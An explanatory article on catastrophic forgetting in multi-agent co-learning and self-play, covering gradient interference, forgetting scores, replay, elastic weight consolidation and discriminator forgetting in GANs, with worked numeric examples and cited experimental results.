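# Forgetting in co-learning: why agents can lose to opponents they once beat

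## What co-learning improves and what it leaves unprotected

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in one environment, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Often the others are learning too. Forgetting in co-learning occurs when an agent loses, during such training, its ability to do well against an opponent it handled earlier. This can happen even as the agent improves against its current opponent. Researchers have observed it in board games and in large video games such as StarCraft II and Dota 2.

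A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. In current systems it is usually a neural network that takes in what the agent observes and outputs a probability for each possible action, so changing the policy means changing the network's weights, its adjustable numbers. The payoff of a policy is the average reward it earns over many plays of the game. This depends on the opponent, so V(p, q) stands for the payoff of policy p against opponent q. A two-player game is zero-sum if the two players' payoffs always add up to zero. If a game can only be won or lost, V(p, q) can be the share of games that p wins. The two players' win rates add up to one, but subtracting a half from each makes them add up to zero without changing how either player should play.

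*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) sets out two concepts from game theory for learning agents. A best response to q is a policy p that maximizes V(p, q). A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only its own policy, so each policy is a best response to the others. A best response is good against the opponent it answers, but it may lose every game against some other opponent. In a two-player zero-sum game, no opponent, old or new, can push an equilibrium policy's payoff below a fixed value, which is zero when the two players' positions are symmetric.

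In co-learning, an agent and the agents it interacts with all keep updating their policies in response to one another. They can update at the same time or take turns. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes taking turns, where one agent freezes its policy while the other adapts to it, and then they swap roles. Self-play is the special case in which the opponents are current or past copies of the learning agent. Past copies must be saved during training, and these frozen copies are called checkpoints. The simplest form of self-play uses no older checkpoints and trains the agent only against its newest version.

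The main attraction of co-learning is that it automatically supplies opponents of the right strength. A player learns little from opponents who are much stronger or much weaker. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out that opponents in self-play match each other in skill, which produces a natural curriculum. IBM researchers used self-play in 1992 for the backgammon program TD-Gammon, and later systems used it to reach superhuman play in Go and chess.

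### The missing guarantee

Many co-learning methods do not guarantee that an agent's current policy remains effective against an opponent's previous policy, as Zhou, Asher and colleagues (2019) observed in *On Memory Mechanism in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a study of when agents benefit from remembering what has happened in a game. They compared this problem to forgetting in discriminative models, which sort inputs into classes, and in generative models, which produce new examples such as images. In both, training on new material can destroy an earlier skill, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting.

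This claim concerns what many of the methods, but not all, guarantee, and it leaves open how often they fail. At that point in their argument, Zhou and colleagues illustrate it with a sketch of a possible failure. Writing out a single update makes the reason for the claim clear.

Let pₜ be the agent's policy after t updates and qₜ the opponent's policy at the same moment. A typical update moves the agent's weights a small step in the direction that raises the payoff against qₜ most steeply:

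pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + α ∇V(pₜ, qₜ)

Here p stands for the weights of the network, α is the size of the step, and the gradient ∇V is the list of numbers that shows how the payoff responds to a slight change in each of the agent's weights. Now take an opponent qₛ from some earlier moment s. Its payoff term, V(p, qₛ), appears nowhere in the formula, so whatever happens to that payoff is a by-product. For a small step the change in it is approximately

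α ∇V(pₜ, qₛ) · ∇V(pₜ, qₜ)

which is the step size times the dot product of two gradients, one for the old opponent and one for the new. If the gradients point in roughly the same direction the product is positive, and practice against the new opponent also helps against the old one. At right angles they leave the old payoff about where it was. If they point in opposing directions, the payoff against the old opponent falls, and no term in the update pushes back.

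A guarantee against forgetting would require an extra condition, for example that V(pₜ, qₛ) never drop more than a small tolerance below its previous best value. Ordinary co-learning imposes no such condition. Even the gain against the current opponent can be lost, because the opponent is updating too, and in a zero-sum game its updates move in the direction that lowers the agent's payoff. Two evenly matched learners can therefore each win about half their games throughout training, whether their play against other opponents improves or worsens.

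### How an old opponent wins again

Consider an invented strategy game in which a player can spend its money on soldiers, on defences or on growth.

1. The opponent uses policy A, an all-out early attack. The agent loses for a while, then learns to build defences in the opening minutes, and beats A.
2. The opponent stops attacking and moves to policy B, which puts everything into growth. Against an agent that wastes its early money on walls, B wins.
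3. The agent adapts to B. It drops the defences, grows just as fast, and wins again. During this stage it plays no games against A, so its training data hold no sign that anything has been lost.
4. A returns, finds no defences, and wins.

A returns in the last step because the agent has dropped its defences, which makes an early attack a good reply to the way it now plays. An opponent that is still learning is rewarded for rediscovering that attack. *Consolidation via Policy Information Regularization in Deep RL for Multi-Agent Games* (Malloy, Sims and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about competitive games in general, where opponents can learn to take advantage of an agent that forgets the right response to some behaviour. The sequence can then start over, as in rock-paper-scissors. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the announcement of a StarCraft II agent that reached the game's top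 league, describes such an agent as "chasing its tail" and calls forgetting the most salient drawback of self-play.

Agents can also forget without any cycle. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI's account of the system that beat the world champions at that game, calls this problem strategy collapse. An agent needs only a narrow set of strategies to defeat its immediate past version, so it may lose the ability to play against a wide variety of opponents. This can happen even if no earlier opponent returns during training, in which case the weakness goes unnoticed until somebody finds it.

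In the invented game, a more careful agent might have sent a scout to look for soldiers and remained able to counter both A and B. Whether such a policy exists depends on the game.

### A score for what the agent has lost

To speak of forgetting one needs a number, and research on classifiers has a suitable one. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, studied networks that learn a series of classification tasks one after another. They defined forgetting of a task as the best accuracy the network ever had on it, at any earlier stage, minus its accuracy now. The definition carries over to games if opponents take the place of tasks and payoff takes the place of accuracy:

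forgetting of qₛ at time t = (the largest V(pₗ, qₛ) over all earlier checkpoints pₗ) − V(pₜ, qₛ)

Suppose an agent trains against three opponents in turn, q₁, q₂ and q₃, and we save a checkpoint after each stage. Each checkpoint then plays a long match against every opponent. The win rates in this table are invented.

| Agent's checkpoint | Against q₁ | Against q₂ | Against q₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
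| p₁ (after training on q₁) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| p₂ (after training on q₂) | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| p₃ (after training on q₃) | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Someone who watched only the training games would see the win rates on the diagonal (0.70, 0.75 and 0.75), which look healthy. They would miss the drop in the first column, where the agent's win rate against q₁ has fallen from a best of 0.80 to 0.30, so its forgetting of q₁ is 0.50. Against q₂, its best earlier win rate was 0.75 and its current one is 0.80, so its forgetting is −0.05. A negative score means that later training helped against an old opponent.

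The agent's best result against q₁ came at the second checkpoint, after it had finished training on q₁, which is why the definition takes a maximum. Comparing p₃ with p₁ alone would give a loss of 0.40 and miss the skill the agent gained in between. Chaudhry and colleagues make the same case with a classifier whose accuracy on its first task goes from 0.7 to 0.8, then 0.6, then 0.5. Their measure gives 0.3, while comparing the final accuracy with the first gives 0.2. They also average the score over all earlier tasks. In the table that average is 0.225, which makes the collapse against q₁ look fairly mild because the small gain against q₂ offsets part of it. For games, it is safer to look at each opponent separately.

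An agent can also perform poorly against an opponent without having a high forgetting score. If it never learned to beat that opponent, it has nothing to forget, so its score can be zero even though it loses nearly every game.

Real training runs do show losses of this size. In *Territory Paint Wars*, Singh (2026) trained two agents on a small game in which each tries to own the most tiles of a ten-by-ten grid after 250 steps. One agent won 73.5% of its matches against a player that moves at random after 8,000 training games, but only 21.6% after 12,000, a loss of about 0.52 on the score above. Its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50% over the same period, so the usual training curve did not show the decline. This result comes from a single run of a small game, and the test opponent was a random player rather than a saved checkpoint. The random player still roughly resembles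 an early opponent, because Singh's networks begin training with nearly equal probabilities for all actions.

*Reproducing AlphaZero on Tablut* (2026) applied the self-play method of DeepMind's AlphaZero to an old board game of attackers against defenders, and tested the model against a pool of its past checkpoints. Up to the 75th of 100 rounds of training, the model won roughly 70–80% of these games as both attacker and defender. By the end, its win rate had fallen to 52% as defender and climbed to 86% as attacker, while its overall rating had risen steadily. Some of the defender's decline may be due to better attackers joining the pool, so it doesn't measure forgetting alone. Still, the result shows that an agent's overall rating can rise while its results on one side get worse. Ding (2026) similarly warns, in *ShuttleArena*, a simulated badminton environment, that a policy can improve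 against the current pool of opponents and become worse against an older style.

### When an earlier opponent matters

Many early opponents are merely weak, and an agent that still beats them easily loses nothing by no longer practising against them. Forgetting is a problem when early opponents played differently from later ones, because the agent may well face that way of playing again once people start using the agent.

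Zhou and colleagues distinguish internal agents, which the designer still controls at the time of use, from external agents, which someone else supplies. If every agent is internal, the designer can deploy the agents that trained together as a group, so it doesn't matter if they have lost skill against their former selves. The designer has no such control over external agents. In the paper's driving example, a car that learned to drive among other learning cars has adapted to the habits those cars ended up with, and human drivers may have quite different ones. A human driver may more closely match an aggressive style that the other cars tried early in training and then abandoned.

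How much forgetting an opponent matters also depends on the designer's goal, and Zhou and colleagues distinguish two. If the goal is the best average payoff over some expected mixture of opponents, losing to qₛ reduces the payoff in proportion to how often opponents like qₛ appear, so a rare one hardly matters. If the goal is the best guaranteed payoff whatever the opponent does, a single forgotten opponent can decide the result, particularly if the other side is free to look for it. OpenAI's Dota 2 team was in something like this second position against professional players. It held that its agents must have encountered a wide variety of situations in training to withstand the strategies humans use, though an early encounter helps only if the agents still have the skill when training ends.

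Zhou and colleagues use "opponent" for any other agent, even one that shares the same goal, and Malloy and colleagues likewise count a failure to act well with familiar "compatriots" as catastrophic forgetting. An agent that adjusts to a new teammate's conventions can forget the old teammate's. Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Coordination As a Realistic Scenario for Lifelong Learning*, measured this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and rely on one another's hints. Their agent trained with five partners in sequence, and they applied Chaudhry and colleagues' score to the game's 25-point scale, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With Adam, a common rule for turning gradients into weight changes, average forgetting was 0.60, equivalent to 15 of the 25 points. It was zero when the agent trained with all the partners together.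 Plain gradient descent reduced forgetting in sequential training to 0.15. The partners were frozen, so only the agent was learning. When Nekoei and colleagues made preliminary attempts with partners that also learn, they found the task extremely difficult for current methods.

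## How new training erases old skills in classifiers and generators

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen first observed catastrophic forgetting in 1989, in a small network that was learning to add. They trained it on sums with a one in them, such as 1+5 and 1+8, and then on sums with a two, without going back to the first set. Seff, Beatson and colleagues (2017), in *Continual Learning in Generative Adversarial Nets*, describe how the network forgot the first set as it learned the second. McCloskey and Cohen called the effect "catastrophic" because it was much worse than human forgetting, according to the review *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024).

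Zhou and colleagues compared an agent's earlier opponents to the sums with ones. They cited one study of classifiers and one of image generators. In both, old and new skills share the same weights.

### Interference between gradients

A network's loss measures how wrong its outputs are on some set of examples. Training lowers the loss by moving the weights a small step against its gradient. After a step of size h on new data, the loss on the old data has changed by about

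−h (g_old · g_new)

where g_old and g_new are the gradients of the two losses. This is the dot product from the previous section, with a minus sign because training lowers a loss but raises a payoff. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, speak of transfer when the two gradients point in similar directions and of interference when they oppose each other. Neither can happen unless the two skills use some of the same weights, so a network that kept its skills entirely apart would forget nothing, but practice at one skill would never help another.

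Suppose a network has two weights, w₁ and w₂. It multiplies its first input by w₁ and its second by w₂, then adds the results. The loss is half the squared error. The old example has inputs (1, 1) and the right answer 1, and the new one has inputs (1, 0) and the right answer 0. With w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, the network gets both right, so it can represent both skills at once.

Suppose that training on the old example is nearly finished and both weights stand at 0.4.

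- On the old example the output is 0.8, the loss is 0.02 and the gradient is (−0.2, −0.2).
- On the new example the output is 0.4, the loss is 0.08 and the gradient is (0.4, 0).

The dot product is −0.08, so a step of size 0.1 on the new example should raise the old loss by 0.008. The step lowers w₁ to 0.36 and raises the old loss to 0.0288, an increase of 0.0088. If training on the new example continues, w₁ goes to 0 while w₂ stays at 0.4, because the new example doesn't use the second input. The new loss is then zero, but the old loss is 0.18, nine times its original value. Training on the old example as well would have raised w₂ to make up for the fall in w₁.

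The formula can underestimate forgetting. If training on the old example had finished completely, with both weights at 0.5, the old gradient would be zero and the formula would predict no forgetting from the first new step. But the old loss does rise, reaching 0.125 by the time the network has learned the new example. In *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in deep networks, where the dot-product estimate captured little of the actual forgetting and sometimes even predicted an improvement. An estimate that included curvature, meaning how fast the slope of the old loss changes as the weights move, did much better early in the new training.

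Only a few directions in a large network's weight space have high curvature, so random weight changes would mostly miss them and cause negligible forgetting. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, however, nearly 10% of the weight change from new training lay along the most sharply curved 0.06% of directions. The pattern held even when the old task was recognising images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences. Peng and colleagues trace it to the old training, which leaves weight matrices that transmit signals along only a few directions and so steers later gradients into the same small region. Their mathematical argument covers simplified networks without the usual nonlinear steps.

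Gradients still explain the damage if one adds up the dot products over the whole run. In the case that starts from 0.5, a single new step gives the old example a gradient of (−0.05, −0.05), which opposes the new example's gradient. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove that the loss on old training data rises by at most the negative of the sum of the dot products, each weighted by its step size, plus a term that depends on the squares of the step sizes. With a constant step size, this second term grows in proportion to the number of steps. If the step size shrinks during each task, each task adds no more than a fixed amount to the term, however long the task lasts.

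In practice, optimisers rarely follow the plain gradient. Adam, for example, uses a running average of past gradients and rescales the step for each weight separately. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) therefore compares old gradients with the step the optimiser takes. Adam's averaging and rescaling may partly explain why agents trained with it forgot so much more than those trained with plain gradient descent in the Hanabi experiment of Nekoei and colleagues.

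### Classifiers that learn in sessions

For classifiers, Zhou and colleagues cite Kemker, McClure and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, who disputed claims that the problem was solved. Earlier tests had relied on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with only ten classes. Kemker and colleagues added 200 species of birds and 100 kinds of sound, and trained networks in a series of sessions under three conditions:

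- *Scrambled inputs.* The network learns the same classes in every session, but each session shuffles the input numbers into a new fixed order.
- *New classes.* The network first learns half the classes and then the others one at a time.
- *New medium.* The network learns the birds and then the sounds, or the other way round.

Their main measure of retention is

Ω_base = average over later sessions of (accuracy on the first session's material ÷ accuracy of a network trained on everything at once)

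A value of 1 means the network kept everything. A second score, Ω_new, is the network's average accuracy on each new session right after learning it. A third, Ω_all, applies the same division as Ω_base to all the classes seen so far.

When an ordinary network learned new classes one at a time, Ω_base was 0.060 for digits, 0.020 for birds and 0.016 for sounds. Ω_new was 1.000 on all three, but this means little because each new session contained a single class, so a network that gave every input the newest label would get the same score. Scrambled inputs did less harm, with Ω_base at 0.434, 0.488 and 0.186 respectively and Ω_new above 0.9 throughout. Ω_base averages over the whole run, so it cannot show whether a network lost its skill all at once or gradually. The score of Chaudhry and colleagues can show this if it is computed after every session.

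### Generators that learn one category after another

The image generators are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which consist of two competing networks. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish these from real images. In the versions used here, the generator also receives a label for the category of image to produce.

Seff and colleagues trained such a generator on the digits 1 and 2 together, and then on 3 alone. It lost the ability to draw the earlier digits. When they held the random input fixed and asked for a 1 at intervals during the new training, the image gradually turned into a skinny 3. The discriminator no longer saw any real 1s or 2s, so it learned to accept only 3s, and all of the generator's training went into producing what the discriminator would accept. (The discriminator can forget too, as Liang, Li and colleagues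 (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, argue.)

Seff and colleagues judged forgetting by looking at the images. Wu, Herranz and colleagues (2018) measured it in *Memory Replay GANs*, the study that Zhou and colleagues cite for generators. They trained a generator on the ten digits one after another, had it draw each digit by label, and checked the drawings with a classifier trained on real images. After the tenth digit, the classifier's output matched the label 10.06% of the time on MNIST, about what a generator would score if it drew the same digit for every label. A generator that learned all ten digits together scored 96.92%, so the network could hold all ten, and the low score came from learning them in sequence.

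In a second experiment, the generator learned to draw bedrooms, kitchens, churches and towers in turn, with 100,000 photographs and 20,000 training steps for each. It began to forget earlier categories within the first few steps of training on a new one. When it moved from kitchens to churches, for example, it had to draw blue sky for the first time. It began by adapting what it had learned for indoor scenes, so the walls of its bedrooms turned blue.

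### Replay and elastic weight consolidation

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old training data with the new so that updates again include the old gradient. In the two-weight example, a step on both examples moves the weights from (0.4, 0.4) to (0.38, 0.42). The new loss falls to 0.0722 while the old loss stays at 0.02, and further steps lead to (0, 1), where both losses are zero.

Replaying old data requires somewhere to store it. Riemer and colleagues use a small memory and a sampling rule that gives every example seen so far the same chance of being in it. A generator can instead produce the old examples itself, so Wu and colleagues save a copy of the generator before each new category. In joint retraining, the copy generates images of old categories, and the new training treats them as real data. In replay alignment, the current generator is trained to match the copy's output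 pixel by pixel when both receive the same old label and the same random numbers. Joint retraining preserves the general ability to generate bedrooms, for example, while replay alignment also preserves the colours and point of view of a particular bedroom.

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, object that stored data must grow with the number of tasks. Their alternative, elastic weight consolidation or EWC, saves the weights at the end of the old task and penalises movement away from them:

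L(w) = L_new(w) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the saved value of weight i, and λ sets how much the old task counts. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how strongly the old task depends on that weight. Near a minimum it equals the curvature of the old loss along that weight, so EWC resists movement where Peng and colleagues found the damage. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring on each weight, stiffer for the weights that matter more. When they made all the springs equally stiff, the network kept its first task but could not properly learn a second, whereas with the Fisher values it learned both.

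The two-weight example also shows a weakness of the penalty. It treats each weight separately, so it does not account for the way a rise in w₂ would make up for a fall in w₁. At the starting point (0.5, 0.5), both Fisher values are 1. With λ = 1, the weights settle at (0.25, 0.5), where each loss is about 0.031. No value of λ leads to (0, 1).

EWC's effectiveness depends heavily on the test. In Kemker and colleagues' experiments, it raised the average Ω_all from 0.600 to 0.913 when networks moved between birds and sounds, but made almost no difference when new classes were added one at a time (0.087 against 0.085 for the ordinary network). A method that stored and replayed all its training data scored 0.818 on that second test. However, it largely failed to learn new sessions in the other two conditions, and it took 1,123 minutes to train on the birds, compared with 15 for the ordinary network.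 Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), who repeated the EWC experiments on scrambled and rotated digits, again found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting but made new learning slightly worse.

On generators the early results conflict. Seff and colleagues reported that EWC preserved old digits well apart from some noise around the edges. The accuracy figures of Wu and colleagues are much less favourable:

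| Training method | MNIST digits | House numbers | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories together | 96.9% | 84.8% | not reported |
| One at a time, unprotected | 10.1% | 10.1% | 15.0% |
| One at a time, with EWC | 77.0% | 33.0% | 14.3% |
| One at a time, joint retraining | 97.0% | 66.5% | 79.2% |
| One at a time, replay alignment | 97.0% | 66.8% | 81.0% |

The disagreement may come partly from the set-up, since Seff and colleagues taught the house-number digits in two groups of five and Wu and colleagues taught them one at a time. Seff and colleagues also found that EWC failed without category labels. Without labels, the same random numbers had to produce both old and new images, and the discriminator's pressure outweighed the penalty, however large it was.

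Replay is imperfect because generated images can be a poor substitute for real data. When Wu and colleagues trained a classifier on house numbers from the joint-retraining generator, it got only 20% of real ones right, even though the generated numbers were recognisable. A better network raised this to 51%. Errors can also build up as a generator learns from its own images, and *GAN Memory with No Forgetting* (2020) found that Wu and colleagues' method produced blurrier images of old categories with each new category it learned.

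### Forgetting when the task stays the same

In the cases described so far, someone always switched the task. Researchers have recently studied whether a network can forget without such a switch. This is closer to co-learning, where opponents change continuously, with no marked boundary between one and the next.

Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, start from a different definition. A learner's predictions express what it currently knows, so data drawn from those same predictions contain nothing new to it. If training on such data changes the predictions on average, the learner has lost something. Their measure of the propensity to forget is

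Γₖ(t) = D(q ‖ qₖ*)

where q is the learner's present distribution over future data, qₖ* is the average of that distribution after k updates on self-generated data, and D is a measure of the distance between the two.

Suppose a learner uses Bayes' rule to predict whether a coin will land heads, and its belief has the weight of ten earlier tosses, six of them heads. It predicts heads with probability 0.6. Updating on one imagined head would raise this to 7/11, and updating on one imagined tail would lower it to 6/11. Since the learner imagines heads 60% of the time, its average prediction after the update is still exactly 0.6. Sanati and colleagues prove that exact Bayesian learners always have this property. A learner that instead takes a gradient step of size 1 on the log-odds of heads would average about 0.595, so it forgets slightly even though the coin never changed.

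In the experiments, small networks trained by gradient descent forgot in every setting, even when the data distribution was fixed, and forgetting rose sharply when the task changed. Some forgetting was useful. Training was fastest at a moderate level, because a learner that retains everything adapts slowly. For an agent facing opponents, this measure of forgetting complements a payoff score. It can detect a change in behaviour that no test match has revealed, but it doesn't show whether the change makes the agent lose any games.

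In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) studied language models that learn to reason by trial and error on a fixed set of problems, with an automatic checker rewarding correct answers. The training data still change, because the model trains on its own answers, which change as it learns. A problem also provides no signal when the model's attempts all succeed or all fail, so the set of useful problems keeps shifting. Shen and colleagues call the resulting loss of skills endogenous forgetting because the learner itself causes these changes in its training data.

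They measure forgetting with two quantities, each averaged over test problems. Attained gain is the model's best success rate so far on a problem minus its initial rate. Unrecovered loss is that best rate minus the current one. Net improvement is attained gain minus unrecovered loss, so a model can improve overall and still have a large unrecovered loss. Unrecovered loss is close to the score of Chaudhry and colleagues, but its best rate includes the current checkpoint, so it is never negative.

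To isolate the effect of order, Shen and colleagues collected the successful answers from a training run and had fresh copies of the starting model imitate them, changing only whether the answers were in their original order or shuffled. The original order caused more unrecovered loss in all six combinations of model and subject. For one Llama model on programming problems, the loss was 12.4 percentage points in the original order and 4.3 when shuffled. The original order also produced larger attained gains in all six combinations, but in four of them the extra forgetting outweighed the larger gains.

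Shuffling requires answers that the model has not written yet, so it cannot be used during live training. Shen and colleagues instead used replay, in which the model keeps practising its own earlier correct answers, with a preference for problems it now rarely solves. Unrecovered loss fell in seven of eight settings. With an eight-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, it fell from 17.5 points to 4.5, and final accuracy rose from 34.4% to 41.3%, although the attained gain shrank from 28.2 points to 22.1. These stored answers are safe to practise because the checker will always mark them correct, whereas a line of play that once won a game may work poorly against the next opponent.

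In the eighth setting, puzzles in which letters stand for digits, ordinary training had less unrecovered loss than replay, but only because the model stopped learning early. It forgot how to solve puzzles it had solved before, and without any correct answers to them, it had nothing to learn from. Ordinary training ended at 31.8% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for replay.

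## A discriminator that faces a changing generator

The discriminator of a GAN classifies images as real or fake, and its opponent, the generator, supplies the fake ones. The generator keeps changing, and its updates push it toward images that the current discriminator classifies as real. The discriminator therefore falls between the classifiers of the previous section, whose tasks an experimenter chose in advance, and an agent in co-learning.

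Both networks train on one objective:

L(D, G) = mean of log D(x) over real images x + mean of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random inputs z

D(x) is the probability the discriminator assigns to x being real, and G(z) is the image the generator makes from the random numbers z. The discriminator's updates raise L and the generator's updates lower it, so the two play a zero-sum game. Many practical versions give the generator a slightly different loss with the same aim. At equilibrium, the fakes have the same distribution as the real images, and the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every image.

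At each step, every fake in the second mean comes from the current generator. Earlier versions of the generator no longer exist, and Liang and colleagues note that saving them, or enough of their images, can take too many resources to be practical. Old fakes are therefore missing from the discriminator's update, just as old opponents are missing from an agent's. Liang and colleagues treat each stage of the generator as a new task for the discriminator, although the real images stay the same.

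### How an old fake regains a high score

For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator has a simple form. It goes back to the original GAN paper of 2014, and Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use it in a method for training language models:

D*(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_gen(x))

Here p_real(x) and p_gen(x) are the densities of real and generated images at x. Suppose an early generator produced grey smears that look like nothing in the real data. The optimal score for a smear was 0 while the generator was producing them. Once it stops, both densities are zero, the formula gives 0/0, and the objective no longer constrains the score for a smear. Training on newer fakes may then raise that score as a side effect.

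Other old fakes regain a high score for a different reason. Generators often suffer from mode collapse, which means they produce only a small part of the variety in the real data. Suppose the real data form eight equally common clusters, and the generator has collapsed onto cluster A. The best score at A is (1/8) / (1/8 + 1), or about 0.11, and the best score at the other seven clusters is 1, so the generator's fakes would score higher if it moved. If it moves to cluster B, the best score at A jumps to 1. Even a discriminator with unlimited capacity would make this jump, because the generator no longer produces fakes at A.

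Liang and colleagues trained a GAN on eight such clusters, arranged in a circle. The collapsed generator moved round the circle from cluster to cluster and eventually returned to the first. They conjecture that catastrophic forgetting in the discriminator makes this cycling possible. The calculation above suggests that the objective would encourage some cycling even if the discriminator kept its old skills.

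### Protecting the discriminator's weights

To show forgetting directly, Liang and colleagues trained a GAN on the MNIST digits and drew 70,000 images from the generator at regular intervals, which gave them a series of fake data sets from successive stages of training. They then trained a fresh discriminator to convergence on each set in turn, without going back to earlier ones. Each time it moved to a new set, the share of the previous set's fakes that it could recognise dropped steeply. EWC, the penalty that holds important weights near their old values, reduced the drop but did not prevent it.

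So the fakes from successive stages of one GAN differ enough to cause forgetting. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the discriminator in ordinary GAN training doesn't train to convergence at each stage, so the size of the drop is a weaker guide to what happens there. The data sets were also fixed in advance, so no generator could exploit what the discriminator had forgotten.

Using EWC during live GAN training raised three difficulties. A generator changes gradually, so there is no natural point at which one task ends. Storing a copy of the weights and their importance for every task would take too much memory. And the early discriminators are poor, so a penalty that protected them forever could stop the network from improving. Liang and colleagues simply declare a new task every α steps, and they replace the separate penalties with a single one:

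(λ/2) Σᵢ Sᵢ (wᵢ − Pᵢ/Sᵢ)²

At the end of each task, Sᵢ becomes γSᵢ + Fᵢ and Pᵢ becomes γPᵢ + Fᵢwᵢ, where Fᵢ is again the Fisher information of weight i. Pᵢ/Sᵢ is therefore a weighted average of the past values of weight i. The discount factor γ is below 1 so that old discriminators gradually lose influence on the penalty. In the best-performing setting for EWC alone on the eight clusters, α was 10 and γ was 0.99, so a snapshot lost half its influence after about 690 steps of a 25,000-step run.

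The results on the eight clusters are averages over ten runs. Liang and colleagues report the Inception Score, a rough measure of sample quality and diversity. The real data score about 7.87 on it.

| Method | Inception Score (mean ± standard deviation) | Uses past weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN | 2.84 ± 2.33 | No |
| Penalty pulling all weights toward zero | 5.97 ± 1.67 | No |
| Spectral normalisation | 6.76 ± 2.02 | No |
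| Penalty pulling all weights toward their past average | 7.31 ± 0.16 | Yes, all weights equally |
| EWC | 7.67 ± 0.11 | Yes, important weights most |
| EWC with spectral normalisation | 7.71 ± 0.06 | Yes, important weights most |

EWC raises the score from 2.8 to 7.7, nearly the value for real data. But a penalty that pulls weights toward zero, and so preserves nothing about the past, achieves about 65% of that gain. Spectral normalisation, which limits how steeply the discriminator's output can change, achieves about 81%. Much of the improvement may come from restraining the discriminator in general. The standard deviations are some evidence that memory helps, though. They are small for the methods that use past weights and large for those that don't, which suggests that some runs without past weights still went badly.

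Liang and colleagues tested EWC on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of a pretrained network's features for real and generated images, and lower is better. EWC reduced the FID of a standard convolutional GAN, DCGAN, from 41.4 to 34.8. The gains were smaller for GANs that already used a stabilising method: from 30.2 to 29.7 with a gradient penalty, and from 27.2 to 25.5 with spectral normalisation. They report the best values obtained, with no spread over repeated runs, so the gain with a gradient penalty in particular may be noise.

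They also tested a GAN that writes image captions. With EWC, its captions overlapped more with human ones, a sign of fluency, but also more with each other, so they were less varied. If forgetting were the main cause of collapse in that model, protecting the discriminator should have increased variety.

### Forgetting during ordinary GAN training

Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, had the same idea a few months before Liang and colleagues, and looked for forgetting while both networks were still learning. On eight clusters, the discriminator at step 3,500 classified fakes from step 3,000 as real. On MNIST, they recorded the discriminator's scores for a fixed set of fake images between steps 10,000 and 200,000, and individual images' scores rose and fell seemingly at random. This is good evidence that a discriminator in normal training loses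 its ability to reject old fakes.

Thanh-Tung and Tran say the discriminator forgets because training uses no information from earlier fakes, and because the current task can differ so much from earlier ones that what it learns for one is useless for the other. They also found that the discriminator can forget real data. When the fakes are all in one small region, it can separate them from distant real points without learning what those points look like. To counter this, they gave real images ten times the weight of fakes in the discriminator's loss. On CIFAR-10, this raised the average Inception Score over ten runs from 2.05 to 3.38 and cut the standard deviation from 0.91 to 0.08.

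A discriminator can also lose more general knowledge. Chen, Lucic and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Supervised GANs via Auxiliary Rotation Loss*, trained a GAN on the 1.3 million photographs in ImageNet without their labels. Every 100,000 steps, they tested how well a simple classifier could name the object in a photograph from the features in the discriminator's last layer. Accuracy rose for the first 500,000 steps and then declined. The discriminator needs features that identify objects only while they help it detect fakes, and no features would help against a perfect generator.

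Chen and colleagues also trained the discriminator on a task that never changes, identifying how many quarter turns a real photograph has been rotated. The decline disappeared, and the best FID of three runs improved from 56.7 to 47.6. However, they also rewarded the generator for images whose rotation the discriminator could detect, so better retention may not explain all of the improvement.

### Replaying old fakes

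Two years earlier, Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2016) had trained a discriminator on old fakes as well as new ones in *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training*. Their generator takes computer-rendered pictures of eyes, rather than random numbers, and makes them look like photographs. The resulting images are used to train a program that estimates where a person is looking. They reasoned that any image the generator has ever produced is a fake, so the discriminator should reject all of them. Half the fakes in each training batch come from the current generator and half from a buffer of older ones. After each step, new fakes replace a random part of the buffer.

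Without the buffer, the generator brought back artefacts that the discriminator had forgotten, especially around the corners of the eyes. The gaze-estimation program trained on those images had an average error of 12.2 degrees, compared with 7.8 degrees with the buffer.

Liang and colleagues object that replay halves the number of current fakes in each batch. Thanh-Tung and Tran argue that the number of samples needed to represent a distribution grows exponentially with its dimension, so a buffer of images can cover only a small part of what past generators produced.

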